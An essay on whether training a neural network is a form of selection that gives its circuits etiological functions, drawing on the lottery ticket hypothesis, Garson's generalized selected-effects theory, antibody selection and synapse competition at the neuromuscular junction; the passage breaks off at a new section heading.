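# The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Biological Function: Is Training a Neural Network a Form of Selection?

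## Functions, neural networks and the argument to be tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the network does a task well. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random starting values contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that would learn the task about as well as the full network if trained on their own. Some researchers describe training as a kind of selection, in which some parts of the network last and others fade.

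Selection is also a standard explanation of how the parts of organisms come to have functions. A circuit in a neural network is a set of weights and units that together carry out an identifiable computation. If training is selection, the circuits in a trained network may have functions in the same sense that a heart does. Whether they do depends partly on facts about networks and partly on what a function is.

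### What a function is

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound that doctors find useful, but only pumping is its function. The etiological account of function explains this difference by causal history, or etiology. Hearts exist today because pumping blood, unlike making the sound, helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce.

An etiological function is a past effect that explains why a thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) summarizes an early formula that Larry Wright gave in 1973: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Later philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, tied the "because" to natural selection. In their selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favored it.

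In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2016) lists three things that a theory of function should explain. One is the difference between a function and a lucky accident. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only helping with breathing is a function. The selected-effects theory gets this right, because noses existed long before glasses.

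An item's function should explain why the item is there. When biologists say that zebra stripes deter biting flies, they often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. Earlier zebras' stripes deterred flies, and this helped cause later zebras to have stripes. The explanation therefore doesn't require backward causation, even though a zebra has its stripes before they deter any flies.

Finally, it should explain how the item can malfunction. An arm broken in a skiing accident still has its function, though it cannot perform it for some weeks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the similar example of a damaged pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even when it cannot do so. If an item's function depends on its history, the item can keep that function when damaged, because the damage does not change its history. Philosophers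 call this aspect of functions "normative", which can mislead because the word here implies nothing about values or what anyone ought to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these requirements canonical in the debate, although not everyone accepts them. Robert Cummins rejects the malfunction requirement. On his causal-role account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, so a heart with a hole that keeps it from circulating enough blood lacks the function. Circuits in trained networks fairly clearly have causal-role functions, because a researcher who works out what a circuit contributes to the network's output has found one. The etiological claim is stronger because it includes an explanation of why the circuit is there and allows for the circuit to malfunction.

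Designers can also give things functions. A trackpad is for moving the cursor because someone built it to do that. A neural network is an artifact too. Its engineers choose its size, layout and training data, but they do not normally choose its circuits. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* that networks find patterns that people recognize as features only afterwards. If an individual circuit has a function of its own, that function probably has to come from the circuit's history in training.

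### How a network learns

The basic unit of a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its output. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (de Miranda, de Lima and Farias, 2025) uses the measurements of a flower as an example. The inputs are 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2 (the length and width of a sepal, then of a petal), the weights are 1, 0, 0.5 and −0.3, and the bias is 0.5. The sum is 5.1 + 0 + 0.7 − 0.06 + 0.5 = 6.24. The second weight is zero, so the width of the sepal does not affect the sum. A network consists of many such units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

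Before training, the computer usually sets the weights by random initialization. It draws each weight independently, often from a bell curve centered on zero, without using any information about the task.

Training then needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is the square of the difference between the network's answer and the right answer, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent reduces the loss step by step. For each weight, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

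new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. The input is 2 and the correct output is 3. If w starts at a random value of 0.5, the network outputs 1, and the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the loss is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The network then outputs 2.6, and the loss falls to 0.16. A second step takes the weight to 1.46, close to the ideal value of 1.5.

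Training a real network adjusts all its weights this way at once, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of the others, because they all contribute to the same answer and the same loss. The update rule contains no term for a subnetwork or a circuit, so calling training "selection" describes the combined effect of many updates.

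Many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In *Building a Neural Network from Scratch* (2026), the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets its strength. Each step therefore also shrinks every weight by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. If both are 0.1, the fraction is 1 percent, and a weight of 0.5 that makes no difference to the loss shrinks to about 0.18 in a hundred steps. A weight that does reduce the loss shrinks too, but the slope of the loss counteracts the shrinkage.

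Large language models train with gentler settings and for much longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the published settings of four of them, all with a weight decay of 0.1. One of them, Llama-3 8B, has a peak learning rate of 0.0003. At that rate, each step would remove 0.003 percent of a weight, and an idle weight would lose half its size in about 23,000 steps. The listed data and batch size imply a run of roughly 3.75 million steps, which is easily long enough for idle weights to fade.

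A neural network is overparameterized when it has many more weights than it needs to fit its training data. In practice, the extra weights help because they give training more directions in which to move when it gets stuck on a plateau, where no small change improves the network's performance much.

Large language models are less clearly overparameterized, because a network can be very large without having more weights than its task needs. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each weight. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), early flagship models such as GPT-3 had only one or two. Llama-3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens and 8 billion weights, had 1,875. This ratio is only a rough guide to whether a model is overparameterized. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the drive to build ever larger models is based on the assumption that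 current ones are still underparameterized for language.

### Subnetworks and masks

A subnetwork is what remains of a network when some of its weights are set to zero. The mask is a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove.

Suppose random initialization has given a unit these four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
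| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subnetwork | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

For the flower above, the weighted sum without the bias is 3.61 with the full set of weights and 4.73 with the subnetwork. The mask has changed what the unit computes, although the two remaining weights still have their initial values. Choosing a mask and adjusting weights are therefore different ways to change a network, and much of the later evidence depends on distinguishing them.

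Four weights allow 2⁴ = 16 masks, including the one that keeps every weight and the one that keeps none. Each additional weight doubles the number. Donner and colleagues use a toy network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. It has only 42 weights, but they allow more than four trillion masks. Most of these subnetworks overlap. For instance, the masks 1001 and 1100 both keep the first weight, so any change training makes to that weight affects both subnetworks.

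### Training described as selection

Zeki Doruk Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, compares the training of overparameterized networks to selection. In Erden's description, the random starting weights supply the variation, and gradient descent is the selective force, amplifying patterns of weights that reduce the error and diminishing the others until the network settles into a state where the fittest patterns remain.

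Erden adds the qualification that evolution goes through many rounds of variation and selection, while training, on this reading, has only one. All the variation is there at the start, and nothing replenishes it. The random choice of examples at each step makes the direction of selection fluctuate a little, but it creates no new variants. Erden uses this lack of new variation to explain why networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, since new learning has to overwrite patterns already in use.

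Other papers draw the comparison differently. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) treats deep learning as two nested evolutionary algorithms. The inner algorithm moves from one setting of the weights to a better one, and the outer one tries different training settings. The variants here are successive versions of a whole network, which never exist at the same time. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) models groups of weights as populations under selection, competing for limited influence within one network. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes the full network as a search space in which training identifies good subnetworks.

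These readings differ on what gets selected. If the variants are whole networks, selection might give the network a function but would not obviously give one to any circuit in it. In the argument below, the variants are subnetworks.

It also goes a step beyond Erden, who calls the surviving weight patterns "functional" because they actively contribute to the network's task. This describes what the patterns do now, and Cummins could accept it. For a pattern to have an etiological function, what it did in the past must also explain why it is still there.

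### The argument

The argument has five premises.

1. At the start of training, a large network contains many different subnetworks.
2. Training keeps or strengthens some of these subnetworks and lets others fade.
3. The fates of the subnetworks depend on one another, so the subnetworks form a population.
4. The subnetworks that last do so because of what they do.
5. Differential retention of this kind is enough to give a thing a function.

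The conclusion is that a trained network's circuits have etiological functions. "Differential retention" means that some members of a group last or grow stronger while others fade, and none are copied.

Suppose a network contains a circuit that responds to fur and helps it to tell dogs from humans. If the conclusion is true, the circuit's function is to detect fur, and it is there because it detected fur during training. The same circuit may also respond to shaggy carpets, but that would be an accident, just as it is an accident that noses hold up glasses. If someone later damaged a few of the circuit's weights so that it no longer responded to fur, it would still be a fur detector, but a broken one. On the causal-role account, it would no longer be a fur detector.

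Experiments and mathematics can provide evidence for or against premises 1 to 4, which are about networks. Premise 1 requires subnetworks that differ in what they compute or can learn, and the number of masks alone does not show that they do. An alternative to premise 2 is that training builds circuits that were not there before. Because the premises are about subnetworks and the conclusion is about circuits, the argument also assumes that a trained circuit is a subnetwork that lasted through training.

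Premise 3 would be false if each subnetwork grew stronger or weaker regardless of the others. Premise 4 rules out survival for irrelevant reasons. For example, a weight might be large at the end of training only because it started large, in which case its size would not indicate how useful it is.

Premise 5 comes from the philosophy of function, specifically Garson's generalized selected-effects theory. The traditional selected-effects theory would not support the premise, because it gives functions only to things that reproduce or get copied, and subnetworks do neither. Garson's theory also accepts differential retention within a population. However, he offers it as an account of biological functions and does not consider failing to cover artifacts a flaw, so extending it to neural networks needs a separate defense.

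## Function as the effect for which something was kept

According to premise 5, differential retention is enough to give a thing a function. Philosophers arrived at this idea by revising earlier definitions, each of which gave functions to things that plainly have none.

### Wright's account and the leaking hose

Wright's formula requires only that a thing is there because of one of its own effects, and doesn't mention selection. Christopher Boorse exploited this omission in 1976 with an example that *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012) recounts. Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks a poisonous gas. The gas knocks out any scientist who comes to mend the hose, so the leak stays. Knocking out scientists is an effect of the leak and the reason it is still there, so by Wright's formula it is the leak's function.

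Many other things keep themselves going in a similar way. Obesity makes people less active, and inactivity promotes obesity. A stick pinned against a rock in a stream may be held in place by the backwash it creates, but making backwash is not the stick's function.

Neander in 1983 and Millikan in 1984 independently proposed the same solution, the selected-effects theory. It excludes these cases because selection requires alternatives. Hearts that pumped well were selected over hearts that pumped less well, but Boorse's leak had no alternative. The theory would also exclude a circuit in a neural network that merely kept itself going during training, with no alternative that could have taken its place.

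### Millikan's demand for copying

Millikan also required copying. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) sets out Millikan's definitions in detail. B is a copy of A, in Millikan's sense, if B resembles A in some respect because of how A was, so that if A had been different, B would have been different too. A photocopy is a copy in this sense, because different words on the original would have produced different words on the photocopy. A child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's, because the child would still have been born with two arms if both parents had lost their left arms in childhood. Genes are copies, and hearts qualify indirectly, because copied genes have the function of producing them.

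Millikan calls the function that comes from such a history a direct proper function. For a heart to have the direct proper function of pumping blood, some of its ancestors must have pumped blood. Its kind of structure must also have correlated with pumping, because it caused pumping, across a group that included hearts built differently. This correlation must help explain why the heart exists, as it does if the genes for that structure spread because such hearts pumped blood.

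The copying requirement is meant partly to exclude cycles. Earlier stages of the water cycle help cause later ones, so without some restriction each stage would have a function. Millikan can exclude the water cycle because nothing in it gets copied. However, the Earth's orbit counts as copying itself in her sense, because the Earth's position and velocity this year depend on its position and velocity last year. She excludes the orbit by requiring selection, but this also excludes the water cycle, which was not selected over any rivals. Neither example shows that a theory that requires selection must also require copying.

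### Garson's parity argument

Garson addresses his argument for dropping the copying requirement to people who already accept the selected-effects theory. It has five steps.

1. The reason to accept the selected-effects theory is that it distinguishes functions from accidents, explains why a thing is there and allows for malfunction.
2. It meets these requirements by citing a past effect that gave a thing an advantage over its rivals.
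3. If a thing outlasts its rivals because of some effect, citing that effect meets the same requirements, even if nothing was copied.
4. Requiring copying therefore excludes some cases for no reason connected with the requirements, which makes it what Garson calls an "unprincipled restriction".
5. Anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory for the reason in step 1 should accept the generalized theory instead.

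Roloff quotes an example from Garson's 2019 book that illustrates step 3. An octopus has a neuron that responds to crabs. The neuron has two connections of equal strength, one to a neuron that causes attack and one to a neuron that causes retreat. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and pain signals weaken the connection that led to the attack. From then on, the octopus will probably retreat from crabs. Garson says that the other connection is there because it causes retreat, and that causing retreat is therefore its function.

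In the example as told, the octopus has met one crab and attacked it, so the surviving connection has not yet caused a retreat and lasted because of what the rival connection did. The example works better if the octopus has met several crabs and escaped unhurt whenever it retreated, because the connection then has a past effect that explains why it lasted. The connection also uses a little energy, but that is a side effect. If damage later stops it from causing retreat, it has malfunctioned, because it still has the same history.

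Trial-and-error learning may already be a case of retention without copying. Millikan accepts that it creates functions, because she regards each repetition of a rewarded behavior as a copy of an earlier one. Garson thinks it may be more accurate to say that one disposition in the animal lasted while others faded. If so, Millikan needs to give up the example, drop the requirement of copying, or say that what the animal learns has a derived proper function, which comes from the learning mechanism.

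The argument does not work against someone who rejects step 1. For example, someone might accept the selected-effects theory because biologists who attribute a function to a trait sometimes just mean that it evolved by natural selection. Garson agrees that this person could have a reason to prefer the traditional theory, but replies that its leading defenders do not argue this way. Millikan and Neander appeal to malfunction, and Tim Lewens, who has reservations about the theory, says that it meets all three requirements. Other philosophers deny that biologists usually have selection in mind when they talk about functions.

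Roloff criticizes step 3. A past effect can explain why a trait became common when things get copied, but when they merely last, it can explain only why a particular individual is still there. The individual also keeps nearly all its properties, whether or not they helped it last. Roloff concludes that functions acquired through retention are at best borderline cases.

This difference is real, but it does not clearly favor copying. A function is supposed to explain why a thing is there, and "it outlasted its rivals because it did this" explains that. It doesn't explain how the thing first arose, but natural selection doesn't explain how the first striped zebra got its stripes either. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson even doubts that natural selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes. He thinks it explains only why stripes are present among zebras in general. If he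 is right, retention can explain something about individuals that natural selection cannot.

### Rocks, pebbles and ball bearings

The usual objection to the generalized theory is that it gives functions to too many things. Justine Kingsbury's example is a beach where waves wear away the softer rocks first, so the harder ones last longer because they are hard. This looks like differential retention, but resisting erosion isn't the function of a rock's hardness, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. William Wimsatt had a similar worry about stars in 1972. Small stars outlast large ones, but low mass is not a function of stars.

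Lewens uses the term "sorting" for processes like the sea moving small pebbles to one end of a beach and leaving large ones elsewhere. He thinks the reasons for believing that natural selection creates functions apply equally to sorting, and that looking for a principled line between genuine functions and the apparent functions of sorted things is probably a "waste of time".

Even Boorse's hose becomes a problem again if a building has twenty leaking hoses, ten of which leak poisonous gas. The staff soon mend the harmless leaks, but the poisonous ones remain because they knock out anyone who comes near. The poisonous leaks outlasted the others because of what they do, so requiring a rival no longer excludes them.

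Restoring the copying requirement would exclude the rocks, the pebbles and the leaks, but the theory would still give functions to too many things. Kenneth Schaffner described a machine that clones ball bearings. Smoother ball bearings are more likely to fall into a gap in the machine, where they get duplicated, so they eventually far outnumber rough ones, but their smoothness has no function. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can also undergo a form of natural selection that includes copying. Garson uses these examples in his reply to Brandon Conley, who would restore the copying requirement. The traditional theory therefore has the same problem, and both theories need a further condition.

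### Populations and linkage

Garson also requires that selection take place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. Rocks scattered on a beach do not form a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. The same is true of the leaks if mending one has no effect on the rest.

Neander objected that the rocks might be in a pile. When waves hit the pile, the rocks grind against one another and the hard ones help wear down the soft ones, so the rocks affect one another's chances of lasting.

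In reply, Garson adopted a measure called linkage from John Matthewson. Linkage is the number of pairs in a group that affect each other's chances, divided by the number of possible pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for a group of *n* members. Garson imagines ten rocks in a flat pyramid, with rows of four, three, two and one. Of the 45 possible pairs, 18 touch, so the linkage is 18/45 = 0.4.

By comparison, when synapses (connections between nerve cells and their targets) compete for a single muscle fiber, only one can stay. If one succeeds, all the others fail, so linkage is close to 1.

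An anonymous reviewer pointed out that linkage would be very low for the whole brain, or even for one region. Garson agreed and roughly estimated it for CA1, a part of the hippocampus with about 250,000 neurons of the relevant type. If each makes contact with 10,000 others, at most 2.5 billion of about 31 billion possible pairs interact, so linkage is about 0.08, much lower than for the pile of rocks.

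The table below includes these three cases, assuming five synapses on the muscle fiber. It also includes two smaller piles of rocks.

| Group | Interacting pairs | Possible pairs | Linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rocks | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Six rocks | 9 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Ten rocks | 18 | 45 | 0.4 |
| Five synapses on one muscle fiber | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Neurons in CA1 | 2.5 billion | 31 billion | 0.08 |

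Garson suggests that a group might need a linkage above 0.5 to count as a population, but he admits that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A worse problem, which the table shows, is that a threshold of 0.5 would make six rocks a population but not ten, although the rocks grind against their neighbors in the same way in both piles. Roloff makes this objection with a pile of three rocks, whose linkage is 1.

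The low figure for CA1 does not worry Garson, because he takes the population to be the set of synapses competing for the same target, not the whole region. This is reasonable, but it means someone has to choose the group before calculating its linkage. If any choice is allowed, two touching rocks in a large pile also have a linkage of 1.

One way to restrict the choice is to draw the boundary around things that interact much more often with each other than with things outside it. This would exclude the two rocks, which also grind against their other neighbors. Roloff doubts that it would pick out the right group in a brain. A neuron's survival depends on the survival of its animal, which competes with other animals, so the neuron's fate also depends on theirs. It isn't obvious why the boundary should fall around two competing synapses.

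Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, questions whether selection requires a population of this kind. Two strains of bacteria in a broth with more than enough food do not affect each other's growth, but a strain that divides faster still becomes more common through natural selection. Two plants at the edge of a desert may differ in how well they withstand drought, without competing for water. Many standard models of evolution also assume that individuals interact only with their neighbors, as the rocks in a pile do. Bourrat concludes that Garson's population requirement is as arbitrary as the copying requirement it was meant to improve on.

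### Garson's revised definition

Other critics gave examples of rocks with high linkage. Peter Schulte imagined a rockfall in which the rocks smash into one another as they roll down a mountain. Conley's example was rocks in a rock tumbler, and Bourrat described small rocks that each wave lifts and mixes together. In his 2024 paper, Garson concedes that linkage does not exclude these cases.

He takes his new answer partly from Schulte, who argues that the members of a population must compete. For Schulte, one thing competes with another if something it does both improves its own chances and harms the other's. A hard rock that grinds down a softer one is not competing with it, because the hard rock gains nothing and is worn down a little too.

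Garson thinks this definition of competition is too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it helps itself and harms others, but it is not competing with them, because competition has to be over something, such as the water. Garson also sees no reason to exclude cooperation, since animals can affect one another's survival by helping each other reach the pool as well as by keeping each other away.

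In the revised definition, a population is a group of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing through their use of a common resource. Each individual's use affects the others' ability to use it. The definition of function is unchanged.

This excludes the rockfall and the tumbler, because colliding rocks do not use anything up. Clay crystals may be harder to exclude. Crystals growing in the same water draw on the same dissolved minerals, so one crystal's growth can leave less for the others. Garson could reply that crystals do not "use" minerals in the relevant sense, but he would then have to say what using a resource involves. His answer would matter for neural networks, because a definition of "use" that applied only to living things would exclude every subnetwork.

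The revision also makes premise 3 harder to defend. According to that premise, subnetworks form a population because their fates depend on one another. Under the revised definition, they must also share something, and one subnetwork's use of it must affect how much the others can use.

Bourrat would avoid the problem by accepting that resisting erosion is a function of hardness in rocks, though an uninteresting one. Garson rejects this because he wants a definition that fits how biologists talk. They attribute functions to hearts, jealousy and the V-formation of flying birds, but not to rocks or hurricanes. He takes this as evidence that a definition that gives functions to rocks describes the wrong process.

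### Functions in degrees

Garson proposed, as an alternative to a threshold, that groups can be more or less like populations. The harder rocks in a pile would then have functions only to a very low degree. Matthewson reaches a similar view from a more general starting point, arguing that natural selection comes in degrees and that biological function therefore seems to as well (described in Kingsbury 2023, *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*).

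It is not obvious what a degree of function would be. If it depends on linkage, it measures how closely the members of a group affected one another in the past, not how well a thing works or how much its effect helped it to last. This view makes malfunction especially hard to understand. A synapse that no longer has the effect that helped it to last seems simply to have failed, and it would be odd if how serious the failure is depended on how many rivals the synapse once had.

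Bourrat proposes a different scale, based on how much change selection has produced. He would start from the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. Things that reproduce would usually score much higher than things that merely last. When a useful variant reproduces, it spreads, and later improvements can build on it, which is how selection can produce something as complex as an eye. Without reproduction, useful variants cannot spread, and selection can only remove some of what was there at the start.

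The two scales give very different results for synapses on a muscle fiber. Their linkage is close to 1, the maximum, but Bourrat's measure would probably be low because synapses do not reproduce. The same could be true of subnetworks, because on Erden's reading of training, all the variation is present at the start and nothing replenishes it. A trained circuit might therefore have a function to a high degree on one scale and hardly at all on the other, so a defender of the argument who accepts degrees of function would need to say which scale is right.

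### Conflicting functions

Harriet Fagerberg rejects the generalized theory because it allows a thing to have conflicting functions. Antibodies evolved to attack foreign particles, but during a person's life the immune system may select an antibody that attacks the person's own healthy tissue. Under the generalized theory, attacking that tissue is a function of the antibody, even though it is a malfunction given what antibodies evolved to do.

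Garson replies that such conflicts are an interesting consequence of his theory, not a defect. He adds that the traditional theory allows them too, because natural selection can work at several levels at once. In water striders, for example, sexual aggression may benefit the individual insect but harm its group. If this is the same kind of conflict, then such conflicts give no reason to prefer the traditional theory.

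Neural networks could have such conflicts too. Suppose most dogs in a network's training pictures are standing on grass and most humans are indoors. A circuit that detects grass might survive training because it helps the network tell dogs from humans. On the generalized theory, its function would be to detect grass, although the engineers wanted a network that recognizes dogs. A circuit's function, on this theory, need not be something its makers would approve of.

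Another objection applies to both the traditional and generalized theories. Selection is often heterogeneous, meaning roughly that it does not favor a trait in the same way in all circumstances. Explaining why the trait is common then requires more than the effects for which selection favored it. *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection* considers several reasons for singling out those effects as functions and finds none satisfactory, except perhaps for a small share of cases involving mental representation. A circuit's survival could also depend on many things besides its effects, including its starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the objection is right, the selected-effects theory is mistaken and so cannot support premise 5.

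### Does the theory apply only to living things?

Garson presents the generalized theory as an account of biological function, but his definition has become less explicitly biological over time. The 2012 version requires differential reproduction or retention within a "biological population". Later versions leave out the word "biological", and the 2024 definition of a population does not mention living things.

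Garson has also suggested applying the theory beyond the parts and behavior of organisms. He thinks some social institutions could have functions, since one institution can outlast another because of what it does, and he says the same about parts of ecosystems. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, examine the ecological case and find that the generalized theory avoids some objections to applying the traditional theory to ecology.

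None of the five steps in the parity argument depends on life either. If a part of a machine outlasted competing parts because of one of its effects, treating that effect as the part's function would distinguish the function from side effects, explain why the part was still there, and allow for cases where the part malfunctions.

The best reason for the restriction comes from Garson's method. He compares his definition of function to the definition of water as H₂O. His definition is meant to identify the process that underlies what biologists say about functions, so what they say is evidence for or against it. Biologists have had little reason to say whether circuits in artificial neural networks have functions, so the theory lacks this kind of support when applied to those circuits.

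However, a definition of this kind normally applies wherever the thing it identifies occurs. Chemists worked out what water is by studying samples on Earth, but H₂O on a comet is still water. If Garson has correctly identified the process that creates functions, that process should create them in a computer too. He could resist a similar conclusion about rocks by pointing out that biologists broadly agree that rocks cannot malfunction, but there is no such agreement about neural networks.

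Artifacts raise a separate difficulty because, as Fagerberg points out, they seem to meet the same three requirements as organs, yet Garson does not include their functions in his theory. A trackpad can break, has side effects such as collecting dust, and has a function that helps explain why it is there. If meeting the requirements were enough, the parity argument would apply to trackpads too.

Garson can answer that a trackpad usually gets its function from what its designers intended. The first trackpad was for moving a cursor even before it had moved one. But if a circuit that nobody designed has a function of its own, that function comes from what the circuit did during training, just as a synapse's function comes from what the synapse did in the brain. The reason for treating artifacts separately therefore does not apply to such a circuit, even though the network that contains it is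 an artifact.

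## Selection and construction in living bodies: antibodies and synapses

Garson developed the generalized theory largely to explain how parts of the brain can gain new functions during a person's life. Neuroscientists think a region on the underside of the brain has the function of recognizing written words, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a region for reading. Garson points out that living things also undergo selection processes other than evolution. Within a single lifetime, the immune system selects antibodies, and the developing nervous system selects some of its synapses. Only the selection of antibodies involves copying.

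### How the immune system selects antibodies

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign substance, its antigen, such as part of a virus, because their surfaces fit together. Animals can make antibodies that fit chemicals their ancestors never encountered, including some that chemists recently invented, so evolution cannot have shaped each antibody to fit its antigen.

In the 1930s and 1940s, the leading explanation for why an antibody fits its antigen was that the antigen "instructs" the antibody by molding it. On this view, a new antibody has no fixed shape until it folds around the antigen, and it keeps the resulting shape afterwards.

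In 1955, Niels Jerne proposed instead that the blood contains small amounts of a huge variety of antibodies before any antigen arrives. The antigen binds to the few that happen to fit, and the body then makes many more of those. Macfarlane Burnet soon applied the idea to cells. In his theory, each cell makes one kind of antibody, and an antigen causes the cells with a matching antibody to multiply. The descendants of one cell are a clone, so Burnet called the process clonal selection.

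Later work showed that this variety arises as an antibody-producing cell (a B cell) develops and builds its antibody genes by joining segments of DNA largely at random. For the larger of an antibody's two kinds of protein chain, a person has roughly 40 usable segments of one type, 23 of another and 6 of a third, so joining one of each type allows about 5,500 combinations (40 × 23 × 6). The smaller chain varies too, and random changes where the segments join add far more variety.

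Each B cell carries its antibody on its surface. When an antigen arrives, it binds to the B cells whose antibodies fit, and these cells start to divide with help from other immune cells. Some of their descendants release large amounts of the antibody into the blood.

Other descendants go through further rounds of selection. Their antibody genes mutate at roughly a million times the normal rate, and most of the mutations make binding worse or leave it unchanged. The cells compete for antigen and for signals from helper cells. Those whose antibodies bind more tightly get more of both and divide again, while most of the others die. Antibodies made late in an immune response therefore usually bind much more tightly than early ones.

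The order of events is the main difference between selection and instruction. A matching antibody binds to its antigen before selection favors it. The antigen explains why the body has so many copies of the antibody, but not why the antibody has its shape. This remains true during the later rounds, because each mutation happens by chance and only afterwards affects the cell's survival.

However, when the infection began, the body may have contained only a weaker ancestor of the antibody that finally dominates. Choosing from existing variants therefore describes the first round of clonal selection well, but not the whole process.

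Antibodies acquire functions on either version of the selected-effects theory. The cells that make them copy their antibody genes, compete with rivals, and multiply because of what their antibodies do. Garson notes that Millikan's account would cover antibodies without change, although Millikan doesn't discuss them. Because antibodies involve copying, they can't be used to test whether retention without copying is enough for a function. Synapses are a better test because they do not reproduce.

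### Competition for a muscle fiber

Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin gave an early and clear account of neural selection in 1976. Neurons first grow a large surplus of connections, mostly at random. Whether a connection lasts then depends on the neurons' activity. Garson quotes Changeux's later summary: "To learn is to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus." Growth and elimination can alternate many times, in different parts of the brain and at different ages.

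Biologists have studied this most closely at the neuromuscular junction, where the end of an axon (the long fiber of a nerve cell) meets a muscle fiber. About ten axons share each junction at birth, according to *Pervasive synaptic branch removal in the mammalian neuromuscular system at birth* (2012), but only one remains in adults. Just before birth, a single axon has branches on about ten times as many muscle fibers as it will eventually keep.

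This loss need not involve competition. Robinson (2012) explains in *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions* that branches might withdraw at random, or that properties of the neuron and the muscle might determine in advance which branch stays. Exactly one branch always remains, which suggests competition but doesn't prove it.

Turney and Lichtman (2012), in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, tested the idea by removing one of the competing axons in living mice. The mice were seven or eight days old and had fluorescent axons. At that age, about half the junctions in the neck muscle studied still have more than one axon, usually two. A week later, fewer than one in a thousand do. The researchers used a pulsed laser to destroy one of the two axons at a junction without harming its neighbor, and most often looked again the next day.

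They succeeded at 15 junctions. At 14 of these, they destroyed the axon that appeared stronger, leaving one that covered only 12 percent of the junction on average. Normally, the smaller axon is about twice as likely as the larger one to withdraw, yet none of the 14 did. If each had a one-in-three chance of staying, the chance that all 14 would stay is (1/3)¹⁴, or about 2 in 10 million. The researchers checked 13 of them after a full day, and 12 had spread over the whole junction, including two that had started with only 1 percent of it.

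The researchers also damaged axons at 87 other junctions in young mice but could not use the results, for instance because tissue had built up over the muscle or the mouse had died. Losing so many cases could distort a close result, but the result was the same at every usable junction.

They then looked at 18 junctions where the losing axon had already withdrawn but was still nearby. After they destroyed the winning axon, the losing one grew back at 10 of the 18. Axons that had not withdrawn far were more likely to return. An axon's withdrawal can therefore be reversed for a day or two after it has lost all contact with the muscle.

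These experiments are strong evidence that the axons' fates depend on one another. The axons at the junction also fit Garson's revised definition of a population, because they share a limited number of sites on the muscle fiber, and a site that one axon occupies is generally unavailable to the others.

### Winning because of what an axon does

The winning axon gains a function only if it won because of something it did, and Turney and Lichtman's explanation leaves this uncertain. They think the losing axon withdraws from a site without being pushed off by its rival, and the empty site then stimulates nearby axons to grow into it. After hundreds of attempts, they observed this sequence once in normal development. By the second day, one axon had left its sites empty, and by the third, the other axon had filled them.

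In their simple computer model of this process, axons give up individual sites at random, and the axon with the most contacts nearby is the most likely to fill each gap. One axon eventually takes over the whole junction, even if all the axons are equally good at driving the muscle. This resembles drift in evolution, in which one variant replaces another by chance. If the model were the whole explanation, the surviving axon's only advantage over its rivals would have been holding more sites.

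Other evidence suggests that an axon's activity does matter. In a cell-culture experiment in *Tumor necrosis factor alpha mediates neuromuscular synapse elimination* (2020), two motor neurons contacted the same muscle cell. One contained a light-sensitive protein that made it fire in response to pulses of blue light. When it fired, the other neuron's axon gradually retracted. The active axon gained an advantage from firing, which is also how it makes a muscle contract. This is closer to what Garson's theory requires, although a dish with two neurons is much simpler than a growing animal.

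Competition does not cause all of the loss. *Muscarinic Receptors in Developmental Axonal Competition at the Neuromuscular Junction* (2022) attributes the final pattern mainly to competition between nerve endings with different levels of activity, but also mentions a noncompetitive reduction in the number of endings each motor neuron can support. Some branches may therefore disappear because their neuron has too many.

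Whole neurons can undergo selection too. Many die during normal embryonic development. More motor neurons survive if researchers graft an extra limb onto the embryo, and fewer survive if they remove one. Some neurons die even after reaching their target, so failing to reach it cannot be the only cause. The usual explanation is that neurons compete for neurotrophic factors, proteins from the target that keep neurons alive. In chick embryos, a few neurons connect to the wrong eye, and about 80 to 90 percent of these die early in development.

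### Closing one eye or both

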